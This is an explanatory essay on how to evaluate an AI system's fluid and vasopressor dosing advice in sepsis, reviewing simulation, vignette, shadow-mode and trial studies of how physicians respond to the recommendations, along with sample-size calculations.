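In 13% of the decisions, the recorded fluid dose was outside all three consultants' ranges. Li and colleagues suggest that something missing from the data may have influenced the treating physicians. A second round with the full notes would help test that explanation, and the lung cancer case shows why it is worth doing. If the judges moved towards the recorded dose, the missing information would matter, and the algorithm would need it too.

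Each judge should give a rating before the panel discusses the case, because otherwise a senior colleague can sway the rest and the final answer won't show how uncertain they were. Suppose five specialists split three to two on every patient. A majority vote would produce one "correct" dose for each patient, but if the panel is typical, another specialist would disagree with that dose about 40% of the time. The Glasgow consultants had only fair agreement even on how ill patients were, but they would have looked unanimous if the researchers had published only a consensus.

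Small panels, such as the three consultants in the study by Li and colleagues, make this worse. More judges help show the spread of opinion, but they don't make up for too few patients. A panel would need about 149 randomly chosen cases to have a 95% chance of being shown at least one example of an error that affects one recommendation in 50.

Researchers should also report how much the judges agree with one another, because an algorithm's agreement with them is hard to interpret otherwise. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, physicians and language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, reviewed emergency cases for missed diagnoses. On a chance-corrected scale similar to κ, agreement among physicians averaged 0.78, while the model that agreed with them least averaged 0.31. In a dosing study, a model that matched each specialist 55% of the time would be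 close to the specialists' own level of agreement if they matched one another 60% of the time, but far below it at 90%.

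## What do physicians do when they see the recommendation?

Panel members can judge a dose without having to treat anyone with it. To find out whether a recommendation changes treatment, researchers have to show it to physicians who are choosing a dose. In the simplest design, a before-and-after experiment, a physician assesses a patient and prescribes a dose, then sees the machine's recommendation and prescribes again for the same patient.

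*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains why the first prescription is useful. Researchers can use that prescription to compare the final decision with what the physician and the machine would each have achieved alone, and with the best result possible from combining the two.

### How far the dose moves

A common measure is the share of the distance to the advice that the physician covers:

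shift = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose).

Suppose a physician first prescribes 700 mL of fluid for the woman with pneumonia, sees the recommended 110 mL and changes the order to 500 mL. The original and recommended doses differ by 590 mL, and the physician moved 200 mL toward the recommendation, so the shift is 0.34. A shift of 0 means the physician kept the original dose, 1 means they adopted the recommended dose, and a negative value means they moved away from it.

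The formula comes from Yaniv's (2004) research on everyday advice. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, people gave their own opinion more weight than the adviser's, and those who knew more about the subject discounted the advice more.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) distinguishes between how close a person's final decision is to the advice and how far the person moved towards it. If the recommendation is 110 mL, a physician who prescribes 120 mL and doesn't change it finishes 10 mL away with a shift of 0. One who goes from 700 mL to 300 mL finishes 190 mL away with a shift of 0.68.

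The ratio becomes erratic when the physician's first dose is close to the recommended one. If a physician prescribes 100 mL, sees a recommendation of 110 mL and then settles on 150 mL for an unrelated reason, the ratio is 5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a study of forecasting, dropped cases with small gaps and limited every ratio to between 0 and 1. This keeps extreme ratios from distorting the average, but it hides anyone who moved away from the advice. The result also depends on the method of averaging. For advice from a human expert, the average ratio was 0.44, while the estimated weight on the advice was 0.55 under a method that gives more influence to cases with large gaps.

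The formula uses no information about the patient. If a typing error turned the recommended 110 mL into 1,100 mL and the physician went from 700 mL to 900 mL, the shift would be 0.5, higher than in the first example. A large shift shows that the advice was influential, which is desirable only if the advice is good. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes appropriate reliance as following helpful advice and rejecting unhelpful advice, so measuring it requires a separate way to judge whether advice is helpful. For fluid and vasopressor doses, researchers have had to use expert opinion.

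Asking physicians for their own dose before showing them the recommendation may also alter the behaviour being measured. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, in *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, argue that a person's own opinion is a main obstacle to using other people's opinions well. A physician who has just told an experimenter "700 mL" may be reluctant to abandon that figure. On a ward, the recommendation might already be on the screen when the physician arrives. Some experiments avoid this problem by comparing physicians who see the advice with others who don't.

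### Advice with an explanation

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied 86 intensive care doctors in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for 12 patients from MIMIC-III. For each patient, the doctor saw either the patient's data alone or the data with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation and an explanation. The explanation listed the five measurements that best fitted the state to which the system had assigned the patient.

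The table shows how far doses were, on average, from those of doctors who saw only the data for the same patient.

| Added information | Fluid (mL an hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes were statistically significant when doctors saw the AI recommendation, with or without an explanation, but not when they saw other doctors' doses. Because these are absolute differences, two groups of doctors with identical information would also show some difference, so the advice does not account for all of the 90 mL.

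The explanation had no measurable additional effect on what doctors prescribed. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements made little physiological sense, and doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. Asking doctors whether an explanation helped is therefore a poor way to learn whether it changed their prescriptions.

Nagendran and colleagues also found that advice made prescriptions vary less from one doctor to another when the recommended dose was lower than doctors' usual dose, but more when it was higher. The greater variation is what one would expect if some doctors raised their doses to follow the advice and others did not.

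### Taking part of the advice

To study how doctors decide on a dose, which average doses don't show, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians at one American hospital system to think aloud while they treated four patients on a screen. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, and picked moments when its advice differed from what most clinicians had done. Participants chose whether to increase, decrease or maintain the dose of fluids and of vasopressors. They saw no advice for the first patient and progressively more detailed advice for the other three.

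Participants chose the same combination as the machine 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% of the time when they didn't. They made only 24 decisions without the advice, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the researchers had made only this comparison, they might have concluded that the advice had little effect.

In the recordings, seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, three either accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The other 12 did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. In 14 of their 36 decisions with advice, they agreed with it about one drug but not the other. One clinician accepted a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added some. Another agreed that the patient might need noradrenaline but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple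 of hours. A third disliked a proposed dose of 75 mL over four hours and compared it to "sprinkling water on her".

Scoring each recommendation as accepted or rejected loses most of this detail. The clinician who wanted to wait would have rejected the advice at noon. But if she gave fluid at noon and started noradrenaline at two o'clock, a record divided into four-hour windows would show both treatments and count as a match.

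The advice may also have led clinicians to choose treatments that neither they nor the machine would otherwise have chosen. Of the decisions made without the advice, 63% matched what most of the senior physicians did for that patient, compared with 50% of those made with it. Of the 36 decisions that were made with the advice and differed from the senior physicians' choice, only six fully matched the machine's recommendation. The drop in agreement with the senior physicians was not statistically significant, but it fits with clinicians combining parts of the advice with their own plans.

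### Six patients in a simulation suite

Researchers at Imperial College London moved the experiment from a computer screen to a simulated intensive care room, because a case on a screen has no patient to examine and no nurse waiting for an order. The room had a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart, a large screen for the AI's advice and an experimenter playing the nurse. The researchers published the prescribing and eye-tracking results in separate papers.

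*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports what physicians prescribed before and after seeing a recommendation. Each of 38 physicians saw six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. In each trial, the physician prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, saw the recommendation and prescribed again. The physician then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

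The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of taking them from a real system. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe. The unsafe ones advised an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. When the researchers tested the cases on colleagues, 93% of the colleagues' judgments matched the safe and unsafe labels.

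Physicians disagreed widely before they saw any advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) covers the 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data. Their first fluid prescriptions differed from the group's mean for the same patient by an average of 217 mL an hour, although they had the same chart, monitor and mannequin. That difference is larger than the woman's entire recorded rate of 175 mL an hour (700 mL over four hours).

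After seeing the advice, physicians changed at least one dose in 105 of the 228 trials (46%). On average, they changed the fluid rate by 80 mL an hour after safe advice and 40 mL an hour after unsafe advice. They changed the noradrenaline dose more after unsafe advice, by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice.

The noradrenaline result shows that similar shifts can correspond to very different changes in dose. Festor and colleagues found that the shift did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. In the eye-tracking group, final noradrenaline doses were 0.04 away from safe advice and 0.30 away from unsafe advice. If we combine these distances with the average movements and assume that all the movement was towards the advice, physicians covered about a fifth of the original distance in both cases. Because the unsafe advice was more extreme,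 the same fraction meant a much larger change in dose for the patient.

Physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion, on the reasonable assumption that a senior colleague would have stopped the treatment. Unsafe advice also prompted some physicians to get help, with requests for a second opinion rising from 40% of trials before any advice to 57% after unsafe advice.

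In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. On a ward where only one in 50 was unsafe, physicians who behaved the same way would stop about 300 of every 1,000 recommendations. Only 17 of those would be unsafe, and three other unsafe ones would get through. Physicians who kept overriding acceptable advice might stop reading it or tire of overriding it. But stopping a safe dose isn't necessarily a mistake, since the physician may have preferred another reasonable dose.

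Festor and colleagues also chose extreme errors on purpose, and they acknowledge that this could make physicians look better at stopping unsafe advice than they are. A dose 50% too high would be much harder to notice, especially when prescriptions vary so much between physicians.

In one of the two unsafe trials, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, first stopped the unsafe dose and then accepted it. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but physicians on a ward also have colleagues who may trust the machine.

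Eye tracking showed that physicians fixed their gaze on the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was dangerous than when it was safe, but almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. They did not look significantly more at the four explanations beside it, and they did not return to the chart or monitor to work out what was wrong. This is weak evidence against explanations in general, because the data cover only nineteen physicians and each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so reading them more closely could not have exposed a faulty explanation.

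### Advice that prompts a different plan

Advice can also influence a physician who rejects it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) observed six intensive care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud about four complicated sepsis cases. For three cases, they saw output from an AI system, such as a recommended treatment, a predicted risk, unusual features of the patient or what past clinicians had done.

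One patient had received a lot of fluid and his breathing was getting worse. Every version of the display mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid, though not always as a recommendation. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six who had no AI output considered them.

In another case, the system predicted that stopping both fluid and vasopressors would give the best outcome. The prediction surprised one physician, who looked for an explanation and realised that the patient's sedative might be lowering her blood pressure. The physician then gave some fluid, against the advice, and planned to stop treatment if the patient improved.

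For the same patient, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease, which would normally be a reason to limit fluid. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag checked the other evidence, decided that the valve problem had resolved and became more willing to give fluid. In a dosing experiment, a shift opposite to the one the flag seemed to suggest would count as negative, and a researcher who set negative values to zero would conclude that the output had no influence.

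### A model that was weakest on difficult cases

A model may be least reliable in the cases where clinicians most want help. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians were sceptical about using AI for routine steps in sepsis, such as the first dose of fluid, but more open to it for later fluids and the choice of vasopressor. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a model on such cases, first in past records and then with physicians between October and December 2025.

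For each patient and four-hour window, the model finds the 100 most similar cases in MIMIC-IV and groups them by which of 12 treatments they received. Each treatment combines one of four fluid choices (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics) with one of three vasopressor choices (none, one, or several). The model then recommends the treatment whose recipients died least often.

A plan such as stopping fluid and vasopressors can therefore look safe only because recovering patients received it. Small numbers can also distort the ranking. If only 10 of the 100 similar patients received a treatment with a true death rate of 20%, there would be an 11% chance that all 10 survived, which would put that treatment at the top of the list.

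Sivaraman and colleagues estimated the value of the model's recommendations in 6,928 patients whose records were not used to train it. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives most weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the model's recommendations. A positive number in the table means the estimated value was higher for the model's recommendations than for the treatment clinicians gave.

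| Patients | Number | Estimated advantage of the model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,928 | 2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Plausible treatments very different from one another | 2,767 | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | 1,465 | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |
| At least four plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
| SOFA score of 10 or more | 1,819 | 2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |

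Patients counted as complex if they met the description in at least a fifth of their windows. The model did significantly worse for patients whose plausible treatments were very different, and for those with abnormal results in many systems, than for the remaining patients. It did not do significantly worse for patients with high SOFA scores, so the problem seems to be conflicting information about the patient rather than severe illness alone. All four intervals for the complex groups include zero, so none of these groups showed a clear advantage for the model or the physicians.

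Even the overall advantage is hard to accept as reported. Survival scored 15 and death −15, with small adjustments for changes in the SOFA score. If the whole 2.97-point advantage came from survival, it would mean about ten fewer deaths per 100 patients, ignoring the discount on later rewards. The trials of fluid strategies found no effect close to that size. The average patient also had 30 windows, which leaves few patients whose treatment matched the model's for long. The fall in complex cases is more informative than the overall figure, but part of that fall could be due to confounding, which may differ between simple and complex patients.

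### Six vignettes and 228 physicians

The researchers then wrote vignettes about six complex patients from the database. One was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, a mean arterial pressure of 61 mmHg and crackles in her lungs after a litre of fluid. For each patient, participants chose among 14 to 16 plans for the next four hours. Five intensive care specialists had already rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the model's output. Each patient had between one and four optimal plans, defined as those with the highest rating.

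In the experiment, 228 American critical care physicians each made decisions for four to six of the vignettes. For each physician, one vignette, chosen at random, came without advice, and the rest came with advice in one format: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues also calculated how often physicians would have chosen an optimal plan if they had always followed the advice.

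| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians' decisions were not significantly better or worse with any format of advice than without advice. The single recommendation came closest to a significant effect, with 1.69 times the odds of an optimal choice (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.58). The interval excludes 1, but the p-value after correction for multiple comparisons was 0.077, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Physicians did make significantly better decisions when shown the single recommendation than when shown options to avoid.

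Before the experiment, the researchers registered a plan to analyse the full ratings from 1 to 7, but they later made the share of optimal choices their main result because it is easier to interpret. The planned analysis also found the single recommendation better than the options to avoid, but only just (p = 0.049). Its estimate for the single recommendation against no advice was smaller, with an odds ratio of 1.22 (interval 0.89 to 1.67). The nine-point gain over unaided physicians is therefore promising, but it needs repeating before it can be reported as an established benefit.

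Some physicians found it frustrating to get several conflicting options, and 23 said being told what not to do was less helpful than being told what to do. These less directive formats were meant to leave physicians more room to think. Warnings could also mislead physicians, because when the options to avoid included a good plan, the share choosing one of those options fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

### Stopping one step short

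The single recommendation was usually not the best plan, yet physicians who saw it did at least as well as those who saw nothing. This is partly because they usually chose a different plan. They chose the recommended one in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. Physicians who ignored the advice completely would have scored about 47%, well above the machine's 31.8%, so beating the machine's score doesn't by itself show that physicians used its advice well.

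However, ignoring some of the advice can't explain a score above 47%. If physicians followed the recommendation in a random quarter of decisions and otherwise chose as they would have unaided, they would make optimal choices about 43% of the time. To do better than both the machine and unaided physicians, they would have to accept mainly the good recommendations, improve poor ones, or think harder about the case. There is little evidence for the first possibility, since physicians moved to the recommended plan about as much when it was poor as when it was good.

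Sivaraman and colleagues favour the second possibility, which they call advice adaptation. They placed the plans on a grid of fluid and vasopressor choices and looked at plans one step from the recommendation. When the advice was poor, 25.5% of unaided physicians chose one of these neighbouring plans, compared with 38.8% of those who saw the advice. When the advice was good, the share fell from 48.7% of unaided physicians to 21.3% of those who saw it. The rise under poor advice was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two changes was.

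Physicians tended to accept the advice about fluid but change the advice about vasopressors. For the woman with the kidney infection, physicians who saw the recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to choose to give fluid and add a vasopressor only if she didn't respond. The model could not have recommended that plan, because none of its 12 treatments depends on the patient's response. Physicians also had information that the model lacked, since the vignettes included examination findings and scans from the patients' notes.

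When the advice was poor, plans next to the recommended one were far more often optimal than those further away, so stopping one step short of the recommendation worked well. But physicians could have produced this pattern without recognising which advice was poor. Unaided physicians already tended to choose plans close to the good recommendations and further from the poor ones. If physicians moved one step towards whatever the machine proposed, many would land on the good recommendations and next to the poor ones. With only six patients, it may be partly luck that the best plan was often next to a poor recommendation. If it had been on the other side of the grid, the same habit would have made decisions worse.

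A before-and-after design could separate these explanations because it would record each physician's decision before they saw the advice. In this experiment, physicians made one decision per vignette, and the researchers inferred adaptation by comparing those decisions with those of physicians who had no advice. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data.

Some physicians may have done better because the advice made them more careful. Seven wrote that it had encouraged them to think again about the patient, and five of these had seen the single recommendation. One felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". If greater care was the main effect of the advice, an irrelevant or random recommendation might have helped almost as much. An extra group that received random advice would test this.

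The machine's score was a poor guide to how often physicians would make optimal choices after seeing its advice. Judging by the recommendations alone, a hospital would have expected optimal choices to fall from 47% to 32%, but they didn't fall. The options to consider had nearly the same score as the single recommendation when followed exactly, yet physicians made optimal choices 48% of the time with one and 56% with the other. Off-policy evaluation has the same limitation because it estimates what would happen if every patient received the recommended treatment. That estimate suits a machine that controls the infusion itself, but not one that advises a physician.

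### Whose decisions these were

The 228 physicians came from lists of 1,691, and people who volunteer for a study of AI may be unusually interested in it or keen to test it. Three-quarters worked at university hospitals, and 78% rated themselves as experts in treating sepsis. Less experienced physicians might adopt poor advice more often. The Imperial simulation included more junior doctors, but it recruited mainly from one group of London hospitals.

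The quality score also depends on the judgment of five specialists, and the plan they prefer may not be the one that saves the most lives. The specialists had to discuss 28 of the 88 plans because their individual ratings differed by more than three points. For some patients, the highest-rated plan scored only 5 out of 7. Most participants had a similar background to the panel, so a recommendation that prompted them to reconsider might have moved them towards what American intensive care specialists usually do. That move would raise the quality score even if common practice is wrong for such patients.

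Vignettes also require physicians to make a decision that they could postpone at the bedside. Participants typically spent under two minutes on each case. They could not raise the patient's legs to see whether more blood returning to the heart improved the circulation, or give 250 mL of fluid and check again after half an hour. In the 2023 study, one clinician said that a disagreement with the machine would be a reason to do such tests. The advice might then help by prompting a better examination, but asking participants to choose from a list cannot record that benefit.

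Each of the 228 physicians saw advice on at most five patients and never learned what happened to those patients. This shows how physicians respond to an unfamiliar system, but not whether they would still question its advice after using it every day for six months.

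## What do bedside studies and randomised trials add?

Studies on working wards can test what vignettes and simulations leave out, such as late blood results, interruptions and real responsibility for a patient. They also carry more risk, so researchers work up to them in stages. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, from September 2026, recommends starting with past records and simulation, then moving on to validation on outside data, silent running on current patients, limited use as advice and finally a controlled trial.

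The AI Clinician had reached the second stage by 2018, when its developers tested it on records from other hospitals. Imperial College London then planned two studies, XP1 and XP2, for the silent and advisory stages.

### Recommendations that the treating team doesn't see

In the silent stage, also called shadow mode, the system runs on current patients, but the team treating them never sees its output. The UK Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* summary defines this stage as "results not provided to duty clinicians".

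According to the registry entry on Syfrah, XP1 would take place at two London NHS trusts (public hospital groups). Senior intensive care doctors would prescribe fluid and vasopressor rates, see the AI Clinician's rates, and then prescribe again. They would also judge the AI Clinician's dose on a five-level scale, from "certainly too low" through "likely appropriate" to "certainly too high". According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, these doctors were off duty and saw de-identified patient data in batches.

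A study like this can reveal practical faults that don't show up in a tidy research database. XP1 was to record how often essential data were missing, how long the system took to respond and how often it froze. A database may also misstate when a result became available. If a nurse draws blood at 12:00 and the laboratory reports the lactate at 12:40, the database may file the result under 12:00. An algorithm tested on those records would receive the lactate 40 minutes before it was available at the bedside. Reviewing patients in batches could hide the same error, but a live system would have to wait for the result.

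Shadow mode also lets researchers compare physicians with each other. For the woman with pneumonia, they would have the duty team's dose, an off-duty doctor's dose and the machine's dose for the same hours, and could check whether the machine differed from the physicians more than the physicians differed from each other. Both XP1 and XP2 excluded patients who were not for full treatment, like the 84-year-old man whose physicians had agreed not to raise his noradrenaline, so fewer disagreements would come from decisions to limit treatment.

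But no patient receives the recommended dose, so shadow mode can't show whether it would have helped. It also doesn't test the machine's whole plan. By 16:00 the woman has received 700 mL, and the machine bases its next recommendation on that amount. If her physicians had followed the machine from noon, she might have been in a different condition by 16:00, perhaps one that few past patients were in. The Evidence Ladder paper warns that a policy may work well on new patients at first and become unreliable once its own recommendations start to change their condition.

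### Three questions at the bedside

In XP2, the system was to run in real time on dedicated computers beside patients in four intensive care units. According to Syfrah (2023), the study would ask the doctor three questions at each evaluation:

- Does the dose appear appropriate, too high or too low?
- Will you modify your prescription because of it?
- Would you intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically?

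Each question produces a different acceptance rate. The table shows how doctors might answer them for 100 recommendations.

| Doctor's opinion of the recommended dose | Number | Appropriate? | Change prescription? | Intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the doctor's own dose | 45 | Yes | No | No |
| Better than the doctor's own dose | 15 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Somewhat too high or too low | 30 | No | No | No |
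| Dangerous | 10 | No | No | Yes |

Researchers could correctly report that doctors found 60% of the doses appropriate, adopted 15% or would have allowed 90%. Only the 15% figure describes a change in treatment, and it is low partly because the machine's recommendation often already agreed with the doctor's decision. XP1's five-level scale leaves a similar choice, because researchers could count a dose rated "possibly too high" as accepted or rejected.

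A clinician's single answer about the system's advice also covers two drugs, the vasopressor and the fluid. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, interviewed a small group of London intensive care doctors and nurses about a real patient, a 45-year-old woman. Seven hours into her treatment, her mean arterial pressure was 99 mmHg, well above the usual target. The AI Clinician recommended about a third of the vasopressor dose she was receiving, but nearly twice the fluid. One junior nurse partly agreed with the vasopressor advice but rejected the extra fluid, fearing overload.

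Some interviewees would use the system mainly when it agreed with them. A first-year doctor would follow it on a night shift only if its advice matched the doctor's own view and seemed sensible, and would still prefer a colleague's opinion. Used this way, the system could have a high acceptance rate while changing almost no patient's treatment.

DECIDE-AI, an international reporting guideline from 2022, covers small live studies of this kind, which come after tests on records and before large trials. Researchers following it should report errors, how users worked with the system, and when and why they departed from its advice. XP2's three questions would supply part of that information but not the reasons for a refusal, and the plan included interviews with only two participants.

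As of December 2026, Imperial does not appear to have published results from either study. XP1 was due to finish in August 2024. At its last update, in October 2023, one trust was recruiting and the other had not started. XP2 was due to run from February to June 2023 with 64 participants, and its record was last updated four days before the planned start. A June 2026 copy of that record, *AI Clinician XP2*, still listed the status as "unknown", the registry's label for a study that has passed its planned completion date and whose status nobody has confirmed for two years.

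XP2's description refers to XP1's safety tests in the past tense, but it dates from early 2023, when XP1 still had more than a year to run, so it is poor evidence that XP1 was completed. The registry doesn't show whether XP2 began. Eight years after the system was published, there is still no public evidence of how it performs on a ward, though the missing results don't mean that it failed.

### When physicians start to follow the machine

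Once physicians see the recommendations, their decisions are no longer an independent reference. If the woman's physician cuts the order from 700 to 500 mL after seeing the advice, the gap between physician and machine shrinks from 590 to 390 mL, even though the algorithm hasn't improved. A study that recorded only the final order would overstate how closely the two agreed beforehand.

XP1 guards against this by asking physicians for a dose before showing them the advice, but that protection weakens with repeated use. A physician who has seen the machine recommend less fluid and more noradrenaline for 50 patients may start to prescribe that way without looking at the screen. The dose they choose before seeing the advice would then already reflect the machine's influence.

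An algorithm's influence on physicians also affects the hospital's records, which researchers may later use to train or test another algorithm. Liu and Duan (2024), in *Beware the self-fulfilling prophecy*, describe a hypothetical patient on high-flow oxygen. An AI system predicts a 70% risk that the patient will need a breathing tube within 48 hours, so physicians insert one immediately. The record seems to confirm the prediction, although the patient might have managed without the tube. A system trained on many such records would predict even higher risks for similar patients.

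Dosing advice can create a related error, even if the advice has no effect on survival. Suppose physicians see recommendations for 1,000 patients. Of these, 600 have a 15% risk of death and 400 have a 40% risk, and the difference comes from bedside signs that nobody records. Physicians follow the advice for 80% of the lower-risk patients and 30% of the higher-risk ones, because they are more cautious with people who look very ill.

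Of the 600 patients whose physicians followed the advice, 120 die (20%), compared with 130 of the other 400 (32.5%). Following the algorithm's recommendations is therefore associated with a death rate 12.5 percentage points lower, and retraining the algorithm on these records could increase its confidence in those recommendations. If physicians followed the algorithm more often, its agreement with them would also rise, and researchers might mistake that for independent support.

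Liu and Duan propose that several specialists review decisions made with AI, so that later systems can learn from corrected data. This could remove some obvious errors, but the specialists wouldn't know how the patient would have done on another treatment. Hospitals should at least record the physician's intended dose before the advice appears, whether anyone saw the advice, and which version of the system produced it. They could also withhold the advice from a random share of patients. Those patients' records would be less affected by the machine, and their outcomes could be fairly compared with those of the other patients.

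### Comparing care with and without the advice

A randomised controlled trial assigns patients by chance either to usual care or to care from physicians who can see the machine's recommendations. In a large trial, this should balance the groups even on signs of illness that nobody recorded. Adjusting past records cannot guarantee that balance.

A randomised trial tests the physicians and the machine together. This matters because, in the vignette experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, a machine that scored well on past records did not significantly improve physicians' decisions.

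Investigators must decide what to randomise. Randomising individual patients requires the fewest people, but the same physician may treat one patient with advice and the next without it. If the physician applies what they learn from the machine to both, the advice also influences the care of patients in the control group. This effect, called contamination, makes the two groups more alike.

Assigning physicians to trial groups doesn't work well in intensive care, because several physicians may treat the same patient over three days. Nurses also adjust vasopressors within limits the physicians set, as Micocci and colleagues describe.

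Assigning whole units avoids most contamination but requires more patients, because patients in one unit share staff, habits and equipment. The required number rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of patients per unit and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between units. With 100 patients per unit and ρ at 0.01, the trial needs almost twice as many patients. Investigators would also need enough units for chance to balance them. With two units in each group, one unusually good team could decide the result.

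Physicians will inevitably know which patients receive advice. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *rct of sepsis machine learning algorithm* describes the same problem in a trial of sepsis alerts, where the investigators concealed the order of assignment from staff and patients, but a phone call to the charge nurse could reveal a patient's group. Death is harder to misjudge than most outcomes, but knowing the group could still affect treatment, including decisions to stop life support.

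### Why the analysis must include ignored advice

Physicians won't follow every recommendation, and counting only the patients for whom they did would bring back the confounding that randomisation removed. In the example of 1,000 patients, useless advice appeared to lower deaths by 12.5 percentage points when followed. If investigators instead compare all 1,000 patients with a similar group who had no advice, both groups have a death rate of 25% and the false benefit disappears. This is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps patients in their assigned group whatever treatment they receive.

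A study at a single hospital shows how misleading it can be to compare patients whose treatment matched a recommendation with patients whose treatment did not. De Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, followed 155 patients under a protocol that called for vasopressin once noradrenaline reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and not before. Care counted as adherent if physicians followed both parts. Of the 98 patients with adherent care, 30.6% died in hospital, compared with 52.6% of the other 57.

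Many patients counted as "adherent" simply because their shock was milder, which explains some of that gap. Physicians gave vasopressin to 54 patients, and the reported percentages imply that they started it too early in 19 of them. At least 63 of the 98 patients in the adherent group therefore never received vasopressin, and under the protocol's definition their noradrenaline must have stayed below the threshold. In the other group, 38 of the 57 patients had reached the threshold, but physicians withheld vasopressin.

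After adjustment for SOFA score, drug doses and other factors, the odds of death were still 2.27 times as high without adherence (interval 1.08 to 4.85). De Nadal cautions that confounding and the timing of treatment could explain the association.

The same caution applies to TREWS, a system that alerts staff to possible sepsis. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when nobody addressed it. It presents this as evidence that such alerts can improve outcomes. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on, and they may have been slower with patients whose illness was harder to recognise or treat. A randomised trial would compare patients whose alerts reached the staff with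 patients whose alerts did not.

### What to measure and when to stop

Death within 90 days is a reasonable main outcome for a system said to save lives. Investigators should also record the doses patients receive. Without that record, a result of no benefit is hard to interpret, because physicians may have ignored good advice or followed advice that made no difference.

Improving a process doesn't necessarily help patients. Clinical Trials Arena reports on a 2026 trial at two emergency departments in San Diego, which tested whether feedback from a language model could increase 66 physicians' compliance with SEP-1, the American sepsis measure. Higher compliance would show that the model had changed practice, but not that more patients survived.

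An independent committee usually examines the results while a trial is running, so that patients don't keep receiving a harmful treatment. Repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm: if investigators tested for a difference at the usual 5% level five times, they would find one about 14% of the time even if the advice had no effect. A common solution is to stop early only if the p-value is below 0.001. Halfway through a trial planned for 3,100 patients in each group, with a death rate of about 23.5%, stopping would require the groups' death rates to differ by roughly five percentage points.

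A dosing system also needs a rule for switching it off. If a misread drug label makes doses ten times too high, the system should be switched off immediately, without waiting for deaths to differ between the trial's two groups. Penalising dangerous doses during training doesn't guarantee that the system will never recommend them, so a separate program should also block them before a physician sees them.

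### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose 25% of patients die under usual care and investigators want to detect a fall to 22%. They accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding this one if it does. The 80% is the trial's power. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

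where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.25 and 0.22, this gives about 3,100 patients per group, or 6,200 in all.

Halving the difference between the death rates roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, because the difference is squared in the sample-size calculation. The table shows what happens if the advice works less well, physicians follow only part of it, or its influence reaches the control group.

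| Situation | Deaths without advice | Deaths with advice | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effect | 25% | 22% | 3,100 |
| Half the effect | 25% | 23.5% | 12,800 |
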